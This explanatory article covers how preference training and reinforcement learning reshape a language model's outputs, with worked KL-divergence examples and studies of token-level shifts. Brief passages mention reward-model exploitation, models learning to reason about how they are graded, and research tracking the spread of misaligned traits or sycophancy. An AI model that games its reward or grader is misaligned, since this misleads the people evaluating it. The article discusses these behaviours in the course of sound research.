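# What preference training and reinforcement learning change in a language model, and what they leave as it was

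## What is being trained, and what would it mean for a behaviour to stay unchanged?

A language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Software builds a response by drawing one token according to these probabilities, appending it and repeating. To make a chatbot, developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune it on example answers, on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and on rewards for answers that a program can check.

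Developers run these later stages to get answers instead of continuations, to produce answers people like better, and to get more mathematics right. But the weights that training changes also determine a response's length, opening phrase, tone and layout. One way to think about fine-tuning is as selection from the wide range of responses the base model already produces. In this view, training makes the better-scoring responses more common, and features that don't affect the score stay roughly as they were. Whether they do has to be tested, and the answer depends on the stage of training and on what "stay" means.

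### The stages and what each one rewards

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token. At every position in the text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. This training produces a model that continues documents. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows how two models continue the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then runs on into scraps of web text about an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, names Bush, adds the dates of two terms and stops. Both models had the fact, but they produce different kinds of text around it.

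Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same loss and changes the data to example conversations. Developers usually mask the user's side, so that only the tokens of the assistant's reply count toward the loss. Without the mask, the model also learns to write the user's questions. The forum post *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data* describes omitting the mask as by far the most common mistake in empirical alignment research. The loss applies in the same way to every token of the reply, so it rewards an opening pleasantry just as it rewards the fact that follows. The model therefore learns the habits of whoever wrote the examples along with their answers.

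Preference training starts with a person (or another model) comparing two responses to a prompt and picking the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response a single score. They usually assume that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well. Researchers call the language model a policy here, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Lambert points out that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) updates the model token by token towards one specific answer, while RLHF works on the whole response and also shows the model what to avoid. However, a single score for several hundred tokens does not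 show which words raised or lowered it.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that compares the model's final answer with the known one or runs tests on its code. The program checks only the outcome, but the update applies to every token that led to it, including the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. According to *Training Pipeline*, a set of teaching notes from Calvin University, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's responses grew longer during training because a right-or-wrong reward is the same for a solution of 5 lines as for one of 500.

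The usual order is the one just given, but the proportions have shifted a lot. Lambert sets out the main recipes. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 (2024) used about a million examples, a million preference pairs and then 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1 was trained in a different order, with a first round of SFT on reasoning samples, a long run of RLVR, a second round of SFT on some 800,000 samples, and a last round of reinforcement learning that mixed checkable rewards with preferences. In 2026, several developers train separate specialist models and distil them into one; DeepSeek V4 used more than ten. A turn of phrase in a released model could therefore have come from any of half a dozen stages, and only comparing checkpoints from before and after each stage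 can show which.

### The objective, the penalty and two ways to measure distance

Reinforcement learning on a reward model has an obvious hazard. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy free to chase its scores can end up writing things no person would like. RLHF therefore maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where x is a prompt, y a response drawn from the policy π, r the reward, π₀ the policy at the start of this stage (typically the SFT model) and E the average over prompts and responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of distance. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing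 onto a few high-scoring answers. The expression has an exact optimum, which is the starting policy reweighted by reward.

For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens, KL(P ‖ Q) is the sum, over all tokens, of P × log(P/Q). Suppose a model can open a reply only with "Yes" or "Sure". Before training it gives each 50%, and afterwards it gives 90% and 10%. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is then

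0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

The KL divergence in the other direction, from old to new, is 0.511, so KL is not symmetric. It also becomes infinite if Q gives zero probability to something P can produce. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693, which makes it convenient for comparing many positions in a text. To calculate it, we average the two distributions, which here gives 70% and 30%, compute the KL divergence of each from that average (0.116 and 0.087), and take the mean, 0.102.

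SFT and RLHF also use KL divergence in opposite directions. Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows that minimising the SFT loss amounts to minimising the divergence of the model from the example data, averaged over the examples. The loss is therefore high wherever the examples contain something to which the model assigns very low probability. The RLHF penalty is averaged over the model's own responses instead, and it increases when the model writes something the starting model would have been unlikely to write.

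The KL penalty penalizes a model's total movement but doesn't specifically protect features that no one meant to change, and it isn't always used. In the first work to apply RLHF to language models, researchers chose a target distance and adjusted β to maintain it. According to Lambert, current practice is to use a small fixed β or, in many RLVR recipes, no KL term. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and the Kimi K3 recipe has no reference policy. When Lambert and colleagues trained agents to work in a computer terminal, they found that a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on zero. If untargeted features stay unchanged in models trained without the penalty, something else must be keeping them stable.

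Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. It takes a fixed set of pairs, a preferred response A and a rejected response B, and minimises

−log σ( β · log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β · log[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each update raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, and Rafailov and colleagues show that the push is strongest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. When they left out that weighting, the model could degenerate.

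Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced and many RLVR recipes use, samples a group of responses from the model for each prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are right, the right ones each get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. In the basic version, every token of a response gets the same advantage, so the opening "Okay, let's see" of a correct solution gets as much credit as its decisive step.

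### Three senses of "unchanged"

A claim that fine-tuning left a behaviour unchanged can mean that the behaviour appears as often as before in sampled text. It can also mean that the model gives the same next-token probabilities in the same context, or that the internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to those probabilities, are the same.

A change can be large by one of these measures and negligible by another. Suppose a model opens a response with "In a nutshell" 0.01% of the time before training and 0.02% afterwards. In relative terms the change is large, because the probability has doubled. But a tester who reads a thousand responses from each version has about a 74% chance of seeing the phrase in neither batch, and would then reasonably report no change. The effect on the KL penalty is also tiny. Counting only whether the phrase appears, the divergence is about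 0.00004, roughly ten thousand times smaller than in the "Yes" and "Sure" example. Yet over a billion responses, the phrase appears 200,000 times instead of 100,000.

A phrase can also become more common in a model's replies without becoming more likely at the point where it occurs. Suppose a model begins the last paragraph of an essay with "In conclusion" 30% of the time, both before and after training, but training raises the share of replies in essay form from 10% to 40%. The phrase then goes from 3% of replies to 12%, only because the model writes more essays. Evidence of this kind is often misread, because a count of phrases in finished text mixes changes in wording with changes in how often the situations that call for that wording arise.

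Activations are an even less exact measure of whether behaviour has changed, because training can alter them without altering the output. For example, the last step of the network turns a list of scores, one per token, into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. To track a trait inside the model, researchers need a direction to measure along. Lambert describes one method, called persona vectors. Researchers prompt the model to show a trait such as sycophancy, prompt it to suppress the trait, average the activations over each set of responses, and subtract one average from the other. A shift along that vector after fine-tuning is evidence that the model has changed internally, though the change may not show in the text.

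How often a behaviour occurs is what matters to a user. Comparing next-token probabilities in a fixed context is a better test of what training did to the model, because it detects changes too small to see in samples and separates differences in wording from differences in situation.

### Targeted and untargeted features

A targeted feature is one that developers intend the reward or the examples to change, and all other features are untargeted. Lambert reports that much of the work of giving a model its character is controlling specific language in the training data, for instance by removing stock phrases such as "Certainly". That word is a target in such a project, but it would be untargeted in a project to improve answers about chemistry.

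Preference training can reward features that nobody targeted. If raters tend to pick longer answers, a reward model fitted to their choices will favour length. Lambert prints two replies to the question of what RLHF is, from versions of Tülu 3 70B before and after preference training. The SFT version writes four paragraphs of plain prose. The version after DPO gives similar information with bold headings, two numbered lists and a set of bullet points, and its reply is longer, even though the developers had used a form of DPO that controls for length. One pair of replies proves little, but the difference fits what Lambert reports of preference-trained models in general. The selection view predicts that untargeted features will change if they are correlated with reward and stay as they were if they are unrelated to it, so a fair test has to separate the two kinds.

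### The "superficial alignment" dispute

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an early and influential version of the idea that fine-tuning leaves most of a model unchanged. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples with varied prompts and answers in a uniform style. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the other 250 themselves. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and those of OpenAI's RLHF-trained DaVinci003 in 65%. The model also beat the same base model fine-tuned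 on 52,000 examples.

The study is good evidence that a thousand examples can turn a base model into a passable assistant by 2023 standards. It is weaker evidence about what stayed the same, because it compared answer quality and did not track the model's other behaviours.

Lambert objects to the word "superficial" for two reasons. First, models trained on small datasets do well on chat evaluations, but the gains do not always carry over to harder capabilities. Base models given reinforcement learning on mathematics learn to write out long reasoning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. Second, Lambert writes that "Style is intertwined with what the information is", and people do get more from an answer that is well organised and pitched at the right level. On this view, changing a model's style also changes how useful it is.

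Lambert nonetheless has a similar view of the mechanism to Zhou and colleagues. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning, as drawing out and amplifying behaviours already latent in the base model. DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning took only about 5% of the computing time of its pretraining, but reinforcement learning's share has been growing, and in the textbook Lambert now expects the elicitation view to hold only for lighter fine-tuning.

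*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) made the dispute more tractable by measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. For some tasks and models, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. A model's best performance was already reachable after pretraining, but getting it could take a program of megabytes or gigabytes. After fine-tuning, a much shorter program achieved the same performance. The measure concerns capabilities, however, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning changed the model's phrasing.

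## Why would training change what is rewarded and leave the rest alone?

When training combines a reward with a KL penalty, a short algebraic proof shows that features unrelated to the reward keep their frequency in the optimal policy. But real training may never reach that policy, and many recipes now drop the penalty, so the speed at which behaviours change during training also matters. The most detailed evidence on speed comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of the company's first open-weight model and forecasts it with an equation from population genetics.

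### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y)/π₀(y) )

where both sums run over all possible responses y. Now take the starting policy π₀, multiply each response's probability by exp(r(y)/β), and divide by the number Z that makes the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log( π*(y)/π₀(y) ) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective makes the terms in π₀ cancel, which leaves

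β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* ).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with Lagrange multipliers and notes that the objective is strictly concave in the probabilities, so it has a single peak.

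The formula is older than language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) derived versions of it for control problems, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

It follows that two responses with the same reward keep the same ratio of probabilities. If a correct answer that opens with "Sure" scores as well as one that opens with "Certainly", training to the optimum multiplies both by the same factor. The same reasoning extends to any feature F of a response. The odds of F are its frequency divided by the frequency of its absence, and at the optimum they have changed by the factor

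(average of exp(r/β) over starting responses with F) ÷ (average of exp(r/β) over starting responses without F).

If rewards have the same distribution with and without F, this factor is 1, and F keeps its frequency exactly, however small β is.

Each answer has to be compared with other answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model often uses lists on easy questions and rarely on hard ones. Across all its answers, those with lists will be correct more often. But if, on each question, answers with lists are right as often as answers in prose, the model at the optimum will use lists as often as it did before training. A researcher who pooled the answers would wrongly expect lists to become more common.

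### Lists and correct answers

Suppose that half of a model's answers to a question are correct and 40% of them use a list. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.5. Each correct answer then gets a weight of exp(1/0.5), or 7.39, and each wrong one a weight of 1. The share of correct answers at the optimum is

(0.5 × 7.39) / (0.5 × 7.39 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.88.

If lists are equally common in correct and wrong answers, they stay at 40%.

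Now suppose that 50% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones use lists. At the start, 40% of all answers still use lists. At the optimum, that share rises to 0.88 × 50% + 0.12 × 30%, or about 48%. The reward doesn't depend on whether an answer uses a list, but lists become more common because correct answers use them more often.

This kind of rise can't take lists above 50%, their share among correct answers, even if every answer becomes correct. A direct bonus for lists has no such limit, as the last row of the table shows. There, lists are unrelated to correctness, but the reward model adds 0.2 to the score of any answer with a list.

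| How lists relate to the reward | Lists at the start | Lists at the optimum, β = 0.5 | Lists at the optimum, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common in correct and wrong answers | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| In 50% of correct and 30% of wrong answers | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Unrelated to correctness, with a bonus of 0.2 | 40% | 50% | 97% |

The two kinds of link to the reward are hard to tell apart at β = 0.5, but at β = 0.05 the small bonus has led the model to use lists in nearly every answer.

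A style can spread during training without scoring better on average, if its scores vary more. Suppose every prose answer scores 0.5, while half the answers with lists score 1 and the other half score 0. The averages are the same, but exp(r/β) gives extra weight to the highest-scoring answers, all of which have lists. At β = 0.5, the share of answers with lists rises from 40% to 51%.

The penalty holds a neutral feature in place less firmly when β is smaller. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows that any policy falls short of the optimum by β · KL( π ‖ π* ), in the notation used here. In the first row of the table, suppose training brings correctness exactly to its optimal level but lets lists drift from 40% to 60%. At β = 0.5, the drift lowers the objective by 0.04, compared with a total gain of 0.22 from training. At β = 0.05, it lowers the objective by 0.004, against a gain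 of 0.47. With no penalty, the drift has no effect on the objective, and a policy that always answers correctly scores the same whether it always uses lists or never does. So if a neutral feature stays the same without a penalty, the reason must be how training moves the model.

None of this covers SFT, which has no reward and, with enough training, moves lists to whatever frequency they have in the examples.

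### How fast a behaviour spreads

Reflection AI trained Beam with GRPO, in which each sampled response pushes the policy towards itself in proportion to its advantage. A behaviour therefore gains from each batch according to how often it appears and how well it scores. Reflection AI writes the gain as

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here θ is the behaviour's log-weight, the score that determines how often it appears relative to its alternatives. In this equation and the next, π now stands for the behaviour's prevalence (the share of responses that show it) instead of the policy. Ā is the average advantage of those responses, and κη is a single learning constant for the whole training recipe.

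The selective advantage g is the gap between the average reward of responses with the behaviour and that of responses without it, measured in standard deviations of reward within a group. Since GRPO subtracts the group's average, responses with the behaviour have an average advantage of g(1 − π), and the others have −gπ. Multiplying each by its own prevalence and by κη shows that one log-weight goes up by κηgπ(1 − π) and the other goes down by the same amount. The difference between them is the behaviour's log-odds, L = ln( π/(1 − π) ), which therefore changes at twice that rate:

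dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

where t is training time in batches. Training amplifies a behaviour if g is positive and suppresses it if g is negative. If g is near zero, the behaviour stays frozen at the prevalence it had after SFT.

The factor π(1 − π) makes rare behaviours slow to change. It is 0.0196 for a habit that appears in 2% of responses and 0.21 for one that appears in 30%. If both have the same g, the rarer habit at first gains log-odds about eleven times more slowly. The rates change as the habits spread, and solving the equation shows that the rarer one takes about sixteen times as long to reach half of all responses.

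Rare habits are also slow to suppress. For a habit at 2%, falling to 1% under a negative g takes about nine-tenths as long as rising to 50% under a positive g of the same size. A rare verbal tic with a mild penalty could easily survive a training run that eliminates a common habit with the same penalty. So a rare phrase's survival through reinforcement learning doesn't show that it had no effect on the reward.

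At the optimum, a given advantage in reward shifts the log-odds of rare and common behaviours equally, but training that stops early will have moved common behaviours much closer to their final level than rare ones.

### The test on 318 runs

To make a forecast, Reflection AI uses a few dozen groups of scored responses to measure a behaviour's prevalence and selective advantage before reinforcement learning starts. The team takes the constant κη from one completed run and reuses it for the others.

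The main test of this reasoning is its prediction for the reward R itself, dR/dt = κησ_R, where σ_R is the standard deviation of reward within a group. For a right-or-wrong reward, σ_R is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.22 when it succeeds 5% of the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Reward should therefore rise quickly where the model's answers are a mix of right and wrong, and level off as they become uniform.

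Reflection AI compared these forecasts with the actual gains in each component of the reward across 318 post-training runs. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.79 with the gains, compared with 0.46 for the pass@k ceiling, which is the score the model would get if only the best of k attempts counted. Squaring the correlations shows that the equation's forecasts account for about 62% of the variation in gains and the ceiling for about 21%. It makes sense that the equation does better, because the ceiling shows how much a model could improve but not how much it will improve in a run of limited length.

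That is a strong result for an equation with one fitted constant, but it concerns gains in reward, which training is meant to produce. Using the same constant and only measurements from before training, Reflection AI also forecast whether misbehaviours that its graders could detect would grow or shrink under different reward functions. It reports that the forecasts were right and that it used such forecasts to design changes that suppressed unwanted formatting habits. It doesn't give a correlation across runs for these forecasts. Neither result directly tests the prediction that a habit with g near zero will stay the same. Testing that would require picking neutral habits in advance and following them through training.

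Reflection AI also found that the model's state after SFT predicted many of its later behaviours, but reinforcement learning could greatly change their prevalence. Forecasts were more accurate when they used both a behaviour's starting prevalence and its selective advantage.

### What causes the advantage, and what gets selected

The selective advantage g is a single number, and we can't tell from it why a behaviour is rewarded. In the example above, lists could have a positive g because the reward model scores answers higher for containing lists, or because correct answers happen to contain them. Changing the reward model would stop the growth of lists in the first case but not in the second.

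*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses this question with a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team tested it empirically on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. Their main concern is misaligned traits, since developers who know which pressure produces one can deal with the cause, but the question applies equally to other traits, such as the use of a stock phrase. The team also argues that debate about how traits spread has been mostly qualitative, and that measurements would give people who disagree something in common to test.

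The behavioural selection model (December 2025) applies selection to cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that influence the model's outputs, perhaps only in certain contexts. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces leads training to strengthen it. Its final influence also depends on a prior, meaning everything apart from selection that makes the pattern more or less likely, including what the model learned in pretraining. The formula for the optimum has a similar form, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence that updates it.

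The same stylistic behaviour can come from different computations. If a model often writes "Let me double-check" in its chain of thought, one computation might produce the phrase when the model is about to recalculate something, and another might produce it after any equation, whether or not a check follows. If both lead to the same text in training, they receive the same reward, but they may behave quite differently on a prompt about poetry. Counting the phrase during training would miss this difference. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that researchers should describe models in these terms because such a vocabulary may correspond better to what training acts on. But cognitive patterns are much harder to count than phrases.

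The behavioural selection model also includes selection by developers, who test their models and revise the training when they dislike the results. A phrase that makes no difference to the reward can still disappear because testers found it annoying. To users who see only the released models, reinforcement learning would seem to have removed it.

### Where the picture breaks down

The equation follows one behaviour at a time and treats g as fixed, but behaviours occur together and their advantages change. In the second row of the table, g for lists starts at about 0.42. It falls to about 0.26 by the time 88% of answers are correct, because even answers without lists are now mostly right, and it tends to zero as lists approach their ceiling of 50%. A forecast that kept g at its starting value would predict that lists spread to every answer.

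A feature's advantage can also start at zero and move away from it during training. *Physics of RL*, a forum post about when models learn to reason about how they will be graded, describes a toy model in which each approach to a task improves with practice, and improves faster the more responses use it. Similarly, prose and lists might start out equally good for mathematics, but if 60% of answers are prose, prose gets more practice and becomes the better format, which leaves lists at a disadvantage. The effect is probably smaller for lists than in the toy model, which assumes that skill gained in one approach doesn't help the other. The post calls that assumption "probably pretty unrealistic", and a model that gets better at algebra in prose should get better at it in lists too. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also explores "rich-get-richer" dynamics, focusing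 on how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects what it learns.

An average can also hide changes. Reflection AI trained Beam to decline factual questions it couldn't answer, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Abstaining therefore has a higher expected reward than answering only when the model has less than an even chance of being right. Training could make the model abstain more on hard questions and less on easy ones, and g could still be close to zero when averaged over a balanced set of questions. Beam's confident errors fell during training, while its accuracy on questions it could already answer stayed roughly the same.

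Training also can't reinforce a response that the model never produces. In the formula for the optimum, a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Language models rarely give any response a probability of exactly zero, so the practical limit is whether training ever samples it. Suppose a habit appears in one response in 100,000 and earns a reward of 1, while responses without it earn 0. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy would show the habit in 99.98% of responses. But a run that samples 80,000 responses has a 45% chance of never producing the habit, in which case the reward can't reinforce it. As *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* puts it, exploration determines which parts of the space of policies "the reward function ever gets to evaluate".

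Larger runs relax this limit. Reflection AI generated over 100 million responses in four weeks, enough for such a habit to turn up about a thousand times. But by the company's equation, the habit's log-odds would at first grow about 2,000 times more slowly than those of a habit that appears in 2% of responses and has the same advantage. Developers who want a rare behaviour usually don't wait for reinforcement learning to make it common. Beam rarely abstained at first, so the team fine-tuned it on examples in which about two-thirds of the answers were abstentions before rewarding it for abstaining.

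Features that don't affect the reward can also change by chance. Suppose two of eight sampled answers are correct and lists make no difference to correctness. If 40% of answers use lists, there is a 16% chance that both correct answers use them and a 36% chance that neither does. The update makes lists more likely in the first case and less likely in the second. These changes cancel out on average, but in any one run they can add up to a random walk. Population geneticists call the equivalent process genetic drift. A KL penalty pulls the feature back towards its starting frequency. Without one, a phrase that drifts close to zero stops appearing in the samples, and training then has almost no opportunity to restore it. Two runs with the same reward could therefore produce models that write differently.

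Finally, the formula for the optimum assumes that training can set the probability of each response separately, but a network produces all of these probabilities from the same weights. Training can therefore affect prompts and behaviours that the reward didn't cover. When OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and fairness in a set of realistic situations, the models did better on over 80% of more than 50 separate benchmarks than a baseline that used the same amount of compute.

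## How many next-token probabilities actually move?

RLVR on mathematics barely changes most next-token probabilities. In the most detailed study so far, an RL-trained model and its base model made nearly identical predictions at more than 83% of positions with one training recipe and at more than 98% with another. SFT changes predictions at many more positions. These measurements support the view that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's behaviour unchanged, but they are weaker evidence about style than they appear.

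The comparisons all use the same method. The fine-tuned model writes a response. At each position in the response, researchers feed the prompt and the preceding tokens to both the fine-tuned model and the original model, then compare the probabilities each gives the next token.

### Base and chat models in 2023

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind to test the superficial alignment hypothesis. They had chat models answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing the most probable token, and looked up each token's rank in the base model. With Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of the tokens ranked first in the base model ("unshifted"), 14.5% ranked second or third ("marginal"), and 7.8% ranked lower ("shifted"). Across three pairs of models of this size, two of them tuned only by SFT, between 5% and 8% of tokens were shifted.

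The words that carried the facts of an answer mostly did not shift. The tokens that shifted were often stylistic, such as "Thank" and "Hello" at the start, "However" and "sorry" before a refusal, "Here" before a list, and the first piece of "Remember" before a closing reminder. Shifts were largest in the first few tokens and became smaller as the response went on. The study is therefore good evidence that knowledge persists through chat training, but it is evidence against the same claim about style, which changed most. That fits the selection view, since developers of chat models want a different style.

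If the base model already had these habits available, a prompt should be enough to bring them out. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt with general instructions and three sample answers in an assistant's style. Human judges compared 100 pairs of answers, each with one from the prompted Mistral-7B base model and one from its SFT version. They preferred the prompted base model in 20.0% of cases and the SFT version in 8.9%, and called the rest ties.

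Ranks are a coarse measure, though. In an answer about who created Superman, the chat model followed "two American comic book" with "artists", which it gave a probability of 48%. The base model gave that word 13% and ranked it third, so the position counts as marginal even though the probability more than tripled. The prompts also differed. The chat model had its usual system prompt, which asks for safe, respectful and positive replies, while the base model had a plain template. Some of the shift towards politeness and disclaimers may therefore come from the prompt rather than from training.

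*Nudging* (2024) repeated the analysis with Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B and found that the base and chat models disagreed more often where the base model was less certain.

### RLVR, position by position

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared whole distributions instead of ranks. The team studied the base model Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained by RLVR. One was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and lets a single update raise a token's probability further than usual, and the other with SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained GRPO recipe. Each RL model generated 32 solutions to every problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and the team calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base and RL models' predictions at every position.

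Divergence was near zero at over 83% of positions for DAPO and over 98% for SimpleRL. DAPO has no KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain why most of its predictions stayed the same. The changes were similarly sparse on AIME 2025, on GPQA-Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions), and in models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Qwen3-8B's predictions were still mostly unchanged after almost twice as many training steps as the 7B model had.

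The DAPO model also solves more AIME 2024 problems than the SimpleRL model (about 45% versus about 26%), so some of its extra movement may come from learning more. The team therefore trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO on the same data and changed only the limit on how far one update could raise a token's probability. With the tighter limit, fewer positions shifted, but the largest shifts were larger.

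On average, divergence is highest at the start of a response, falls through the middle and rises a little at the end. Meng and colleagues link the early shifts to choosing an approach and the late ones to formatting the answer and deciding to stop. Individual responses don't follow this curve closely, and large shifts can occur anywhere in them.

The team also compared divergence with entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over candidate tokens. Entropy is close to zero when the model is almost certain of the next token. Most unshifted positions had low entropy. With SimpleRL, positions with a divergence above 0.1 were mainly ones where the base model had been unsure, but DAPO also overturned some confident predictions. (For comparison, the change in the Superman example comes to about 0.10.)

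The token alone is a poor predictor of whether its position has shifted. Numerals and operators dominate the unshifted positions, and common function words and reasoning terms appear often among the shifted ones. But "the" is one of the most frequent tokens at shifted positions, even though the two models barely differ at the great majority of its occurrences. A list of words that training "changed" would be misleading because the change depends on context.

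SFT shifted the probabilities at many more positions. Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned on 42,000 examples from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek R1, diverged more from the base model throughout the response. At the shifted positions, it was also more likely to favour a token to which the base model had given a low probability.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in Qwen3-14B-Base trained only on mathematics. On mathematics problems, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after one form of SFT. On IFEval, a test of following everyday instructions, it was 0.019 and 0.283 respectively. Reinforcement learning therefore changed the model much less outside mathematics than within it, while SFT changed it about three-quarters as much outside as within.

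### Swapping tokens between the models

A small share of positions could still account for most of what training achieved. To test this, Meng and colleagues had the base model write solutions, but drew the next token from the RL model wherever the divergence between the two models passed a threshold, then let the base model continue. They also did the reverse, with the RL model writing and the base model supplying tokens at the divergent positions. The table shows how many swaps were enough to reach or nearly reach the other model's accuracy. It doesn't count draws where both models produced the same token.

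| Recipe and test | Main writer | Tokens swapped per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | Base model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | RL model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | Base model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | RL model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | Base model | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
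| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | RL model | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | Base model | 230 (6.5%) | about 5% | over 33% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | RL model | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

On AIME 2025, the base model did slightly better than the SimpleRL model when 13 of its tokens per response were replaced with the SimpleRL model's choices. Swapping tokens at random positions instead raised accuracy only slowly, so the position of the swaps matters. Accuracy also changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, which suggests that the gains come from many small decisions rather than one or two decisive ones.

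Many of the swapped tokens would look interchangeable to a reader, yet they led to different solutions. Targeted features are therefore harder to distinguish from untargeted ones, since a choice between two near-synonyms can affect whether the final answer is right. Training may favor a phrase that seems purely stylistic because it helps the model reason correctly, and only measurement can show whether the phrase helps.

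The experiment is convincing evidence that the large shifts are enough to explain the gain in accuracy. Some of them may not contribute to it, though, because the team selected positions by divergence alone. The small shifts could still matter for tone or phrasing, which the team didn't score. In a further experiment, the team trained models with extra weight on the tokens whose probabilities were changing most and, separately, on those changing least. Average accuracy rose from 42.5% to about 45% in both cases, so the result doesn't favour one group of tokens over the other.

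### Old candidates in a new order

Even at the shifted positions, RLVR rarely promoted a token that was very unlikely in the base model. Where divergence was above 0.1, the RL model's top token was also the base model's top token about 30% of the time. It was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases with DAPO and over 90% with SimpleRL. Only about 5% of these top tokens had a probability below 1% in the base model with DAPO, and almost none did with SimpleRL. In the selection view's terms, training mostly selected among variants that were already common.

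Across checkpoints from a DAPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the divergence grew much faster at the most-shifted positions than elsewhere, so the change became more concentrated during training.

This preference for existing candidates depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) applies the same measure to several methods, including RLRT, which is meant to encourage exploration. RLRT raised tokens with a base probability below 0.1% to first place more than ten times as often as the other methods. Meng and colleagues caution that rare promotions of unlikely tokens may matter for reasoning, since they were more common in the stronger models in their study.

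### Why reinforcement learning stays close to its starting point

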